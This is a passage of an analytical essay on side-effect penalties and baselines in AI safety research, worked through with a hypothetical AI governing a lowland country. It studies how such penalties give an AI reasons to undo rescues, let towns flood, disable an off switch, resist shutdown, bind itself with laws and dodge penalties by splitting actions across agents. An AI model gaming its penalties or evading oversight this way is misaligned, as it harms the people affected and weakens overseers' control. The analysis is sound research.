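If the AI did nothing from its first day, a storm would destroy the harbour town in year 3. Storms of the same strength return every winter. The AI can save the town by building a sea wall in year 2, which earns it a single reward of 1. From year 4 on, it loses 0.1 a year because the town still exists, unlike in the baseline. These penalties total 1.7 by the end of year 20. Building the wall and keeping it therefore scores −0.7, while not building it scores 0 because the town is then gone in both worlds.

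The AI does best by building the wall, collecting the reward, and opening the wall after year 4. The next storm destroys the town, the country matches the baseline again, and the AI has lost only 0.1. Its total is 0.9. (Opening the wall before the storm in year 3 would bring the full 1, but then the wall would never have protected anyone.)

A lower scale factor doesn't change this order. With a scale factor of $\beta$, the totals are

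$$\text{keep the wall: } 1 - 1.7\beta \qquad\quad \text{open it after year 4: } 1 - 0.1\beta$$

At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the AI scores 0.83 if it keeps the wall, which is better than not building it, but 0.99 if it opens the wall. For any $\beta$ above zero, the AI gains by opening the wall unless doing so lowers its score by at least $1.6\beta$ in some other way.

The robot in the Vase world has to pick the vase up and put it back, which anyone watching would notice. An AI that runs the coast can postpone repairs to the floodgates and spend the money on something useful, and each postponement would look like ordinary budgeting.

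The penalty for not building is also zero, so the AI can let the town drown without being penalized. Krakovna, writing as Vika, defended this in the comments on a forum post (Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*), arguing that if nobody had ever deployed the agent and someone died in the meantime, the death wouldn't be part of the agent's impact. That seems right for a cleaning robot, but it is much harder to accept for an AI that has replaced the people who used to look after the coast.

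*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests that even unwanted offsetting may do little harm if it comes soon after the action. But undoing an old change can do severe harm, because other people have since made decisions that depend on it. In the harbour town, families who might have moved inland after a first storm have taken out mortgages behind the wall. The penalty doesn't account for this, because a town destroyed in year 5 matches the baseline equally well whether everyone still lived there or most people had already left.

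Naiff and Goel also mention an agent that acted before it had any low-impact requirement. This could easily happen with a governing AI. Suppose the designers add an impact penalty in year 8, after a scandal, and measure impact against a world in which the AI did nothing from the start. The AI then has a reason to undo as much of its eight years of work as it can, including the changes everyone liked.

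### An epidemic and a famine

*Low impact*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, describes a thought experiment in which an AI acts on the same incentive as the Vase agent, but on a larger scale. Someone asks a very capable AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI treats the world's death rate as one of the quantities it shouldn't disturb, so after curing cancer it kills enough people to keep the number of deaths per year where it was.

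Whether a governing AI would have that incentive after ending an epidemic depends on what the deviation measure counts. If it counts deaths or population, every person the AI saved adds to the deviation. If it counts the ten options of the lowland country, ending the epidemic adds to the deviation only if the epidemic would have emptied a district or closed off some other option. The AI would then gain by letting that happen after all.

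After relieving a famine, the AI might not need to do anything to undo the rescue. It sends grain, people survive, and it collects its reward. In the baseline, where the AI did nothing, the famine has emptied the farming districts. If the harvest fails again, the AI can bring the society back to the baseline by sending nothing, and the penalty for differing from the baseline gives it a reason to keep the grain stores low until then.

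People would want the AI to undo some of the things it would undo after an emergency. To stop the epidemic, it may have imposed a curfew and recorded everyone's movements. The baseline contains neither, so the AI also lowers its penalty by lifting the curfew and deleting the records.

Lindner and colleagues separate the two cases by how the effect relates to the task. Offsetting is undesirable when it undoes a consequence of completing the task, which is often the reason for doing it, like the vase being whole, but desirable when it undoes something that was only a means, as when an agent closes the front door it had to open on its way to the shops. By this test, if the AI closed the harbour mouth to boats while building the wall, it should reopen the harbour mouth and leave the wall standing. The inaction baseline gives the AI a motive for both kinds of offsetting.

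One response is to replace the inaction baseline with the stepwise one. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) does this, partly because the stepwise baseline doesn't penalise a single action many times. But the switch removes the incentive for good offsetting as well as bad. Lindner and colleagues found both positions unsatisfactory and called offsetting an unsolved problem.

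### Paying for results that last

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. In the Vase world, the agent would get a reward of 1 for every step at which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for moving it. The agent would then lose future reward if it put the vase back. They argue that although a designer can't list everything an AI shouldn't do, specifying what it should do includes specifying which effects are part of the task.

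Suppose the AI in the harbour town gets a reward of 0.2 for each year from year 4 on that the town still stands, instead of the single reward of 1. It still loses 0.1 a year for the deviation. Keeping the wall for all seventeen years now gives it 3.4 in rewards and 1.7 in penalties, for a net of 1.7.

Vika adds an alternative for cases where designers can't write such a reward. Whenever the AI receives a reward, the baseline restarts from that moment, and the imagined AI is idle from then on. If the AI collects its single reward of 1 in year 2, the new baseline contains the wall. If the wall would hold untended, the baseline also contains the town, and opening the wall becomes a deviation.

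| What the AI does | Single payment of 1 | 0.2 for each year the town stands | Single payment, baseline restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the wall and keeps it | −0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Builds the wall, opens it after year 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Doesn't build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both repairs work in the example, but restarting the baseline relies on rewards being rare, as Vika says. A governing AI pays pensions and clears drains every day. If it earns a reward each time, its baseline restarts every day and becomes almost the same as the stepwise baseline. Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the baseline restarts after a fixed period. The AI would still have an incentive to offset within each period, and the penalty would not count damage that appears after the period ends.

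Lindner and colleagues make three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is complete. The first is that those states can have side effects, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore them. Suppose the wall needs constant repair with stone from a quarry, and the quarry makes an upland district uninhabitable while it operates. The AI's penalty for keeping the wall is now 0.2 a year, half for the town and half for the district. With a reward of 0.15 a year, the AI would give up the wall, and with 0.25 it would keep quarrying. Saving the town may justify making the district uninhabitable, but the designers would have decided that when they chose the size of the reward, probably without knowing about the quarry.

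Lindner and colleagues also point out that many tasks have no finished state and earn their reward gradually. Most of what governments do is like this. A school system earns its reward lesson by lesson, and a country's education is never complete. The designers could reward the AI for each year in which people can read, but being able to read has further consequences. Lindner and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that nobody can attach a reward to every consequence of a task unless the task is simple, so the consequences left out earn nothing.

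Suppose the saved harbour town opens a university in year 8, and the deviation measure, using absolute counting, registers it as one more option. The baseline has no town and therefore no university, so the AI loses another 0.1 a year from year 9, or 1.2 in total, and gets no reward in return. It would do best to keep the town dry and prevent the university from opening. The inaction baseline normally gives the AI no reason to interfere with what people do by themselves, but everything the townspeople do after year 3 depends on a rescue that didn't happen in the baseline. The longer the town survives, the more of what happens in the country depends on that rescue.

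Their last objection is that an AI which goes on earning after the task is done has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide which effects the AI may undo. If a task has a definite goal state, the designers could find the states that follow from it, forbid the AI to interfere with those, and let it undo everything else. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a goal state as an open problem.

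Arbital gives a reason to doubt that this is enough, even with a perfect graph. An AI whose task is to paint all cars pink shouldn't prevent people from noticing the new colour, which is a consequence of the painting. But if the paint consists of tiny self-copying machines, their spread is also a consequence of the painting, and the AI should prevent it. The article considers protecting only the typical consequences of a task, those that most ways of doing it would have. Its counterexample is shutting down a nuclear plant, where nobody would want the AI to aim for a typical release of radioactivity. People tell the two kinds of consequence apart by judging which are good, and impact measures were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

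### Who says what the wall was for

The designer of the task with the vase on a belt knows its purpose, but a society's policies often have several purposes, and people may still disagree about them decades later. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers built Buford Dam on the Chattahoochee River, about forty miles upstream of Atlanta, between 1950 and 1957. Atlanta came to depend on its reservoir, Lake Lanier, for water. A central question in more than twenty years of lawsuits between Georgia, Alabama, Florida and others was whether supplying that water was a purpose of the dam or a by-product.

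The history in the Eleventh Circuit's *In re MDL-1824 Tri-State Water Rights Litigation* (2011) supports both answers. An early report put a money value on power, navigation and flood control but none on water supply, probably because Atlanta didn't need the water yet. A colonel told Congress in 1951 that water supply was incidental, although the Corps' detailed plan of 1949 had listed it among the primary purposes.

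In 2009 a lower court ruled that the Corps had no authority to set aside so much of the lake for drinking water, and ordered it to cut the supply drastically. The Georgia Attorney General's *Georgia Defends Water Rights before the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals* (2011) describes the ruling as making it illegal for three million people to rely on the lake. The judge suspended the order for three years so that the parties could settle or go to Congress. The appeals court then held that water supply had always been an authorised purpose. A year later the Corps concluded that it could grant Georgia's whole request, according to the Georgia Attorney General's *Olens Praises Corps' Lake Lanier Water Supply Opinion* (2012).

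Suppose an AI had built the dam, with an inaction baseline, absolute counting and a yearly reward for each purpose that had a money value in the early report. Supplying Atlanta with water would have earned the AI nothing and counted as a deviation from a river without a dam. The AI would have had a reason to cut the supply, and it could have done so without a three-year delay unless someone had required one.

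The lowland country's sea wall could lead to the same dispute. Some legislators may have voted for the wall to save the town, and others to protect a shipyard. If the reward covers only the shipyard, the AI gains by keeping the shipyard dry and letting the streets behind it flood. The residents would surely say the wall was meant to protect them, but they may not have been present when someone wrote the reward.

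Arbital's fallback is to have the AI list a plan's effects by size and let its operators approve the ones they want. For a cancer cure, the list of welcome effects might be short. For a government, it would cover most of public life, and the operators would need some way to hear from the people affected. Arbital also warns that the AI mustn't have a preference about which effects its operators approve. The yearly reward would give it one. In the lowland country, the AI may also run the court that rules on whether the town was a purpose of the wall. If the court rules that it was, the AI can keep the town for a net gain of 0.1 a year. Otherwise, the best it can do is zero, by letting the town go.

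## The open door: comparing with doing nothing just now

With the stepwise baseline, the AI gains nothing by letting the rescued harbour town drown. That baseline leaves out only the AI's latest step, so once the sea wall is built, the baseline includes it. Likewise, in the Vase world, the agent loses a little reward when it takes the vase off the belt and nothing after that, because the vase is already off the belt in the next baseline. Putting the vase back wouldn't recover the loss.

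In Sushi, the dish moves along the belt whether the agent walks or waits, so the agent is never penalized when the person eats it. This baseline also gives a good result for the fishing villages. In any given year, the villagers keep leaving whether or not the AI acts, so the AI isn't penalized when the last family sells its boat.

### Looking ahead

The stepwise baseline still needs look-ahead to catch damage that arrives after the action that caused it. Krakovna and colleagues build this in by replacing the value of a state with an average over the future that would follow if the agent did nothing more:

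$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\bigl(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is one thing the measure tracks, such as the reachability of a particular state, and $V_x$ is its value. The state $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the world $k$ steps later if the agent does nothing from step $t$ on. The weights add up to 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a vase on a conveyor belt will break two steps from now, the two steps before it breaks have a combined weight of 0.19, and the later steps have 0.81. The agent therefore incurs 81% of the full penalty for a broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt. If the vase took fifty steps to break, the agent would incur only about 0.5% at that point, so a designer who cares about slow damage needs $\gamma$ much closer to 1.

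Turner and colleagues show how much the penalty can understate an action's impact without look-ahead. In their example, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which is worth 1 per step. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, its expected value for that goal is $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it does nothing, the value is still $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the calculation assumes that it will pursue the goal from the next step on and disable the switch then. The difference is only 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would give 250 with $\gamma$ at 0.996, as in their experiments. The version of AUP without look-ahead disabled the switch, and the version that looked nine steps ahead did not.

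In the lowland country, look-ahead means adding up 0.1 for every forecast year in which an option differs, without averaging. If the sea wall stands without upkeep, then under absolute counting the AI loses 1.7 in year 2 for the seventeen years in which the town will exist and otherwise wouldn't. Opening the wall after year 4 would lose it another 1.6, so it has no reason to do that. But with the scale factor at 1, it has no reason to build the wall either, since the reward is only 1. Lowering the scale factor helps here, although it didn't with the inaction baseline. At 0.1, the AI scores 0.83 if it keeps the wall and 0.67 if it opens it.

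Look-ahead also brings in how other people would respond to the AI's actions. If a new bridge would lead families to settle on the far bank, the settlers appear only in the forecast with the bridge, so under absolute counting they add to the penalty for opening it. Once the bridge is open, the AI has no reason to keep anyone out, because the settlers would come even if it did nothing. Before then, though, it has a reason to combine the opening with a rule against building on the far bank. The stepwise baseline removes the motive to stop a change already under way, but it leaves some motive to plan so that people will change less.

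### The door and the red light

In 2020 Krakovna found a kind of delayed effect that look-ahead doesn't handle. It arises when the task requires the AI to start a harmful process that it could later stop.

In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to go from its house to a store. It must open the door to get out, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

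| Where the agent is | What it does | What would follow if it did nothing at this step | Stepwise penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the house, door shut | Opens the door and goes out | The vase stays whole | The full penalty for a broken vase |
| Outside, door open, vase whole | Walks on to the store | The wind breaks the vase | None |
| Outside, door open, vase whole | Closes the door, then goes to the store | The wind breaks the vase | None, or a second penalty if gains count |

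The agent loses reward for the vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next. From then on, a broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door earns the agent nothing and delays its trip to the store. The inaction baseline always compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never left the house. The vase would be intact in that case, so the agent avoids the penalty by closing the door.

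Krakovna and colleagues worked this out from the definitions, without training an agent. Working from the definitions is enough for a world with six states and no chance events. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Krakovna said that writing the example as a small world had clarified what a delayed effect was.

The second example, in Vika's forum post, has higher stakes. An agent is driving a car along a straight road from A to B, and further along a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the car has accelerated, "doing nothing" means continuing at the same speed. When the agent accelerates at A, it loses reward because look-ahead shows that the car would now hit the pedestrian if the agent did nothing more. By the time the car nears the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so the agent loses no more reward by driving on. Under absolute counting, it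 would lose reward for braking.

With the stepwise baseline and decrease-only counting, no scale factor makes the agent both set off and stop at the light. Suppose reaching B earns 10, hitting the pedestrian counts as a deviation of 5, and stopping at the light wastes time worth 0.1. At a scale factor of 1, the agent sets off because the reward of 10 exceeds the penalty of 5, then runs the light to save the 0.1. At a scale factor of 3, the penalty for setting off is 15, so it stays at A. With the inaction baseline, it scores 9.9 if it stops at the light and $10 - 5\beta$ if it doesn't, so it stops whenever the scale factor $\beta$ is above 0.02.

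Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that the penalty has to depend on what things are, since killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Vika answered that the deviation measure should handle this, because hitting a person removes far more options than startling a pigeon and so gets a larger penalty. That seems right about the penalty's size, but a larger penalty doesn't help if the agent has already incurred it and can't get it back.

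### Back to the beginning, and forward again

Because of the door example, Krakovna and colleagues recommended comparing from the start again. Their future-task method imagines an idle agent that has run for as many steps as the real one, then gives both the same new task, such as putting flowers in the vase. If the real agent needs $n$ steps to finish the task and the idle one needs $n'$, the bonus in a deterministic world is proportional to

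$$\gamma^{\max(n,\, n')}$$

The slower of the two sets the bonus, so the agent gains nothing by being better placed than its idle twin and loses if it is worse placed. If the vase is broken, $n$ is infinite and the bonus for that task is zero. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world, an agent with no other reward cannot do better than doing nothing, so it has no incentive to interfere.

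The proof doesn't extend to chance events. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let that happen in those cases and take care of the vase in the other 90%, so it has to compare itself with an idle agent that faced the same random outcomes. A simulator can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't see how anyone could do this outside a simulator. An AI governing a country would need to do it for every storm and bankruptcy.

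Comparing from the start also takes more bookkeeping. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, so an auditor could check it from last year's records. The inaction baseline also depends on how long the AI has been in charge. Krakovna suggests either using a random moment from the history of a world where the AI did nothing as the baseline, or computing a single penalty at the outset by comparing the AI's whole plan with doing nothing. The second option needs a complete model of how the world responds to everything the AI might do, whereas look-ahead needs only the results of doing nothing. Comparing from the start also brings back the motive to undo rescues, which Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to counter.

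Five years later, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) still used the stepwise baseline. Its test is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen into it. The agent has to reach a goal square in a small grid, with vats in the way and sometimes a person trapped in one. It receives a penalty when an action leaves it less able to achieve random goals than doing nothing at that step would have, and a bonus when the action improves the trapped person's prospects.

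In one layout, an agent with only the task reward freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because the vat stood on the shortest route. Adding the penalty cut this to 0.3%. The vats survived but the person stayed inside, since doing nothing is never penalised. When the bonus was added too, the agent freed the person in 99.8% of episodes. The result supports adding a separate reward for helping people, but the experiment barely tests the baseline. Nothing in the grid moves except the agent, so there are no delayed effects, such as those of leaving a door open.

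### The river farmland

The published examples last a few steps, and none involves a government. The lowland country's river shows how the same definitions work over years. In year 1 the AI diverts the river to build a bridge's piers on dry ground. It gets a single reward of 2 for the bridge. The river would keep the farmland usable for all twenty years if left in its own bed, even with nobody tending it. If the river stays diverted, the soil slowly dries out, and from year 8 nobody can farm there.

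The AI loses 1.3 in year 1, which is 0.1 for each of the thirteen years from 8 to 20. It goes ahead anyway, because the bridge is worth 2. By year 4 the piers are finished and the AI could put the river back.

| | River stays diverted | AI puts it back in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction baseline | 1.3 | 0 |
| Stepwise baseline, decrease-only | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Stepwise baseline, absolute | 1.3 | 2.6 |

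Under decrease-only counting, saving the farmland doesn't change the penalty, so even the smallest expense is enough reason for the AI not to do it. Under absolute counting, the AI loses another 1.3 for putting the river back, because this gives the country thirteen more years of farmland than doing nothing in year 4 would. The two penalties together are more than the bridge is worth.

The farmers would find this hard to understand. For four years the AI has been able to prevent their loss, and it has forecast when the loss will come. An official who had caused the problem would at least be embarrassed by it, but the AI has already lost the reward and can do nothing to recover it.

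The stepwise baseline can also make the AI too cautious. Suppose the bridge were worth only 1. Diverting the river for three years and then putting it back would harm nobody, but the AI wouldn't start, because look-ahead calculates what would happen if the AI did nothing after diverting the river, even though it plans to put the river back.

One possible fix is to refund the 1.3 when the river returns to its bed. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, rules out refunds in a related scheme. Chen proposes charging an AI agent a toll for the risk of each action, as an insurer might, measured against a safe default such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. An action that reduces risk incurs no toll but earns no credit. That rule makes sense for impact penalties too, because an AI that earned a refund whenever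 it prevented a loss would earn 1.5 by stopping the villagers from leaving the coast, and the stepwise baseline would again reward interference. Refunding only losses that the AI had caused would avoid this, but someone would have to keep track of who caused what.

### Whether slow drift gets through

The stepwise baseline moves along with the AI, so it might seem to miss a slow decline. Each year's comparison is with a country that has already absorbed every earlier loss. Suppose the AI leaves the river in place but draws off a little more water each year, so that 3% of the remaining farmland goes out of use annually. After twenty years, 54% is left. For this calculation, the option counts in proportion to the land that remains, rather than as either available or lost.

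The suspicion is mostly wrong. Under the inaction baseline, the AI takes a penalty for each loss in every year the loss lasts, for a total of about 0.52. Under the stepwise baseline, it takes a single penalty for each loss, when it draws off the water, but look-ahead includes all the remaining years in that penalty, so the total is again about 0.52.

With Krakovna and colleagues' formula, which averages over the future, each permanent loss counts once at its own size when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The stepwise total is then about 0.046, less than a tenth of the inaction total. The penalty shrinks by the same factor for sudden losses and slow drift, so a larger scale factor corrects it.

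Chen proves the general point for the toll. Let $E_t$ be the exposure to risk that the agent has built up by step $t$, and let $\Phi$ be the total toll due for a given exposure. If each action costs the increase in $\Phi$, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\Phi(E_{t+1}) - \Phi(E_t)\bigr] = \Phi(E_T) - \Phi(E_0)$$

All the terms in the middle cancel, so an agent that splits one large action into twenty small ones receives the same total penalty. Under AUP, splitting the action makes the total penalty larger, because AUP divides each penalty by what the agent could still achieve. If the measured abilities fall by 3% a year, they fall by 46% over twenty years. The penalty is $0.03\lambda$ each year, or $0.60\lambda$ in total, while losing the same 46% in one step brings a penalty of only $0.46\lambda$.

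Drift does escape the penalty if each step has its own allowance. A regulator might reasonably ignore any change below 5% a year to reduce paperwork. A 3% loss each year then draws no penalty, even after nearly half the farmland is gone. Chen's proof holds only inside what the paper calls an underwriting boundary, such as one legal entity over one period. Chen warns that an agent may escape this boundary by opening new sessions, relabelling its actions or working through other agents. An AI that runs twenty ministries could spread one loss across all of them. Overman and Bayati adjust the strength of their penalty as the system runs to guarantee a limit on the rate of violations. This is useful, but it doesn't limit how far permitted steps can move a country over twenty years.

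A loss can also escape the stepwise penalty if it comes about by default. In year 1 the AI could sign a contract that lets a water company draw off a little more each year, with the same effect on the farmland. From year 2 on, the land shrinks whether or not the AI acts, so the AI incurs no further penalty. The total penalty therefore depends on how far ahead the AI forecast when it signed. If the forecast covers all twenty years, the AI incurs the full 0.52 at once, but if it covers only five, the penalty is about 0.04. Under the inaction baseline, the missing land would still count against the AI every year, however short the forecast. The stepwise penalty also completely misses losses that follow from the AI's own idleness, which is a fault in the no-op.

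Even where the totals agree, the inaction baseline gives the AI a reason to restore the land in year 20 and the stepwise baseline does not. Under the inaction baseline, the AI is still losing reward for the missing 46%.

### An AI that ties its own hands

Armstrong also replied to Krakovna's post that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time. This means that an agent expects its later choices to go against what it wants now, and will give something up to restrict them. In an interview on AXRP, Krakovna credits a paper that Armstrong co-wrote in 2017 with first comparing an AI's effects with a world in which it does nothing, so Armstrong is criticizing a line of work he helped to start.

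Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid with a blue button and a red one. The robot earns $r$ for standing on the blue button. Standing on the red one is its only auxiliary goal, worth $p$, so being $n$ steps from the red button is worth $p\gamma^n$. The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The short way to the blue button takes eight steps, comes within three steps of the red one and ends seven steps from it. The robot therefore pays for getting closer and again for moving away:

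$$r\gamma^8 - 2p\,(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$$

Now let the robot block itself, at no cost, from moving south for the next $n$ turns. The red button lies to the south, so this one act puts it out of reach for a long time. The robot pays once for the lost ability, then walks to the blue button without any further penalty:

$$r\gamma^8 - p\,(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{\,n+3})$$

With $p$ at 1, $r$ at 2, $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a block of 31 turns, the first plan scores 0.36 and the second 0.41. A third option, a long detour that stays away from the red button, takes 46 steps and scores below zero, so the robot chooses the second plan and blocks itself.

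The robot gives up its ability to press the red button, which it never meant to use, because the penalty depends on what it could do. People who restrict themselves usually do so because they fear what they'll do otherwise, as when someone hands over the car keys before drinking. The robot also restricts itself under the other two baselines. There the imagined robot stays seven steps from the red button, and the real one lowers its penalty by making sure it can't get there any faster. Designers can remove the inconsistency in theory by treating the restriction as part of the state of the world, but then the robot's reward depends on whether it has restricted itself, which nobody intended.

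A governing AI can do this by passing a law, whereas a robot on a grid needs a special switch. The following example is an inference and applies to measures such as AUP that count what the AI itself could do. Suppose the AI has to trace an epidemic, and the best way is to join all the country's health records into one system. That system would also make the AI better at many other tasks, such as screening job applicants, and absolute counting penalises each of those gains. The AI could therefore first pass a law that bars it, for thirty years, from using the records for anything but tracing. It would lose some reward for the abilities it gives up, but could then build the system with a much smaller penalty.

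Many people would welcome such a law, and some restrictions chosen this way would be good. But the AI chooses them by their effect on its penalty. The same law might stop it from finding out, ten years later, which patients had received a contaminated drug. No current task requires that ability, so the AI loses no task reward by giving it up. AUP was meant to keep an agent able to serve the goal its designers settle on later, but here the agent gives up some of that ability to reduce its penalty.

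A law that the AI can repeal next week barely reduces what the AI could do, so it barely lowers its penalty. The AI gains most from laws that are hard to repeal. If the legislature has to work through the AI's own offices, a law that is hard for the AI to repeal may be just as hard for everyone else to repeal.

### Restarting after each reward

Vika's hybrid restarts the inaction baseline whenever the task earns a reward. It is meant to keep the AI's incentive to close doors while removing its incentive to break rescued vases. When a newsletter summary described the last rewarded state as the baseline, Vika pointed out that this was wrong. Using that state as the baseline would again reward the AI for stopping whatever people did next.

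In the door example, the agent earns its reward only at the store, so the baseline doesn't restart while the agent stands outside the open door. The baseline still contains a whole vase, so the agent closes the door. The car earns its reward only at B, so it stops at the light. In the Vase world, the new baseline contains the rescued vase.

Look-ahead is still necessary at each restart and at the end, as Vika notes. Suppose the lowland country's bridge opens in year 3, with the river still diverted, so the AI earns its reward of 2 and the baseline restarts. Without look-ahead, the penalty never counts the farmland drying out, because the land is still good in year 3 and the new baseline includes the diverted river. With look-ahead, the AI loses 1.3 at the restart. It can avoid that by putting the river back first and opening the bridge a year later, which is the order the farmers would want.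 If it can't put the river back until the bridge has opened, it loses the 1.3 and then has no reason to repair anything, as with the stepwise baseline.

The order also fails if a pension paid in year 2 restarts the baseline while the river is diverted, because the AI loses the 1.3 at that point. A designer could try giving each task its own baseline, so that paying pensions never restarts the one for the bridge. Calculating the penalty would then require attributing each effect to a task. That is easy enough for a diverted river, but it would be much harder for a rise in rents near the bridge, which might come from the bridge, the pensions or neither.

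## The moving car: when doing nothing is a disaster

Restarting a baseline changes when the imagined AI begins to do nothing, but doing nothing may still lead to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues end their paper on stepwise relative reachability with the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where the car will crash if the agent does nothing at any point. The stepwise baseline therefore always contains a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it loses no reward, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway.

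That is the result with decrease-only counting, but absolute counting gives a stranger one, which the paper doesn't mention. Suppose the difference between a safe car and a wreck counts as a deviation of 10, and the coffee accounts for 0.1 of that. The agent's penalty at each step is then 10 if it drives on with a full cup and 9.9 if the cup is empty, so it gains by tipping the coffee out.

The inaction baseline, which compares from the start, helps if the car was parked when the agent got in, since an idle agent would have left it there. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI may take over from a human driver on a highway. The car is then already moving in the starting state, so the inaction baseline contains a crash too. Naiff and Goel extend the problem to any task that needs a sequence of actions and causes harm if suddenly interrupted.

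Researchers recognized this problem early. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds, warned that the inaction baseline is a problem when the default outcome is undesirable. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests for side effects in larger and busier worlds, adds that the stepwise baseline may incline agents to do nothing "precisely when safety demands that they act". Lindner and colleagues call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that must be solved before impact penalties can be used for such tasks.

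### Institutions that can't stop

A governing AI is like the driver of a moving car in nearly everything it does. This comparison is an inference, since the papers discuss cars and robots, not governments. If a pension office does nothing on the day payments are due, people miss their rent. If a court does nothing for a week, people who should have been released stay in their cells.

The AI also takes over these offices while they are running, as it might take the wheel of a moving car on a highway. If the staff leave on the day it arrives, nobody runs the offices in the inaction baseline, where the AI does nothing from the start. The harbour town flooded in that baseline for the same reason.

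Institutions differ in how long they can stop without serious harm. A land registry might get through a month's halt with a backlog and complaints from solicitors, while an ambulance dispatcher can't stop for ten minutes. An AI that runs both has only one no-op, which stops both services.

### The pumps

In the lowland country, the AI takes over the pumps from the engineers at the beginning of year 11. If the pumps stop for a year, all four lowland districts flood for good. The stepwise baseline in each year from 11 to 20 is therefore a country with four flooded districts. Without look-ahead, the penalties for the ten years are:

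| Baseline | AI pumps through year 20 | AI stops the pumps in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 4.0 |
| Stepwise, decrease-only | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, absolute | 4.0 | 0 |

With absolute counting, the AI loses 0.4 a year for ordinary pumping, because the country has four districts that the baseline lacks. If it stops in year 11, it loses nothing that year because stopping is the no-op. It also loses nothing in later years, because by then the districts are gone in both worlds. If keeping the districts dry earns the AI 0.3 a year, pumping scores −1.0 over the ten years and abandoning the districts scores 0.

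Decrease-only counting removes the penalty for pumping, but the AI can still abandon all four districts without penalty. Whether it does so depends on the task reward. If the designers rewarded it for cheap electricity and forgot to include the districts, it will switch off the pumps to save power. Impact penalties are meant to cover omissions like this, but here the penalty is zero.

Adjusting the scale factor doesn't help either. Zero times a larger factor is still zero, and with absolute counting a larger factor makes pumping even less attractive. The usual tuning procedure starts with an idle agent, so the lowlands would flood at the start of tuning.

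The starting-state baseline handles the pumps well, since the districts were dry on the first day. The inaction baseline's results depend on whether an AI that had sat idle for ten years would still have been given the pumps. If not, the engineers are still at work in the baseline, and the results match the starting-state row. But if a law would have transferred the pumps in year 11 whatever the AI had done before, the idle AI lets the districts flood in the baseline, and the results match the stepwise rows.

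The 0.4 is correct in one sense, because the four districts would be under water without the AI's work, and keeping them dry is one of its largest effects on the country. But a smaller effect isn't always safer. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that is like a visitor in somebody's house, but not for one responsible for preventing floods.

### What look-ahead leaves out

Look-ahead catches the vase on the conveyor belt but not the flood, because it compares two futures in which the AI does nothing after the current year. In year 12, for example, one future has the AI pump that year and then stop, so the districts flood in year 13. In the other, the AI stops at once and they flood in year 12. The two futures differ only in year 12, so adding up the forecast years gives 0.4 for pumping and 0 for stopping, as before.

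Krakovna and colleagues' formula reduces the penalty for pumping. It gives the first step of each future a weight of only $1-\gamma$, so when $\gamma$ is 0.99 the AI loses 0.004 a year instead of 0.4. Almost any reward for dry districts would outweigh that, but the formula still gives no penalty for stopping the pumps.

The larger problem is that the comparison leaves out any later harm to the four districts. Suppose that in year 12 the AI builds a toxic waste store whose lining will fail in year 15, making the surrounding district uninhabitable. In an upland district, look-ahead subtracts 0.6, which is 0.1 for each of the six years from 15 to 20. In a lowland district it subtracts nothing, because the district is under water by then in both futures. With absolute counting, the AI's penalty is even 0.1 lower each year once the lining has failed, as with the spilled coffee. The penalty therefore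 gives the AI a reason to put its most dangerous installations among the people who depend on it most.

Lindner and colleagues criticise this form of look-ahead for a related reason. An agent considering a jump can't plan its landing, because the forecast has it do nothing after take-off. They suggest replacing inaction in the forecast with something else, such as the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing actions).

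With yearly steps, this increases the penalty for pumping. Halting the pumps for a single year loses the districts for good, while with pumping they stay dry until year 20. Under absolute counting, the AI loses 4.0 for pumping in year 11, 3.6 in year 12 and so on, for a total of 22 over the ten years.

The suggestion works better when the steps are short. If the AI decides every hour, a one-hour halt harms nobody, and both forecasts then assume normal pumping. The districts stay dry in both, so the waste store shows up as a loss. But if the AI's policy is to leave the pumps off, they are off in both forecasts all year, and the districts flood without the AI ever acting differently from the baseline.

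### Ninety-five days in South Korea

No country has switched off a governing AI, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary computer systems. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out in a state-run data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, and halted 709 government systems. The organisations affected included the customs service, the national police and the national fire agency, according to Free Malaysia Today's *South Korea restores some services after data centre fire* (2025).

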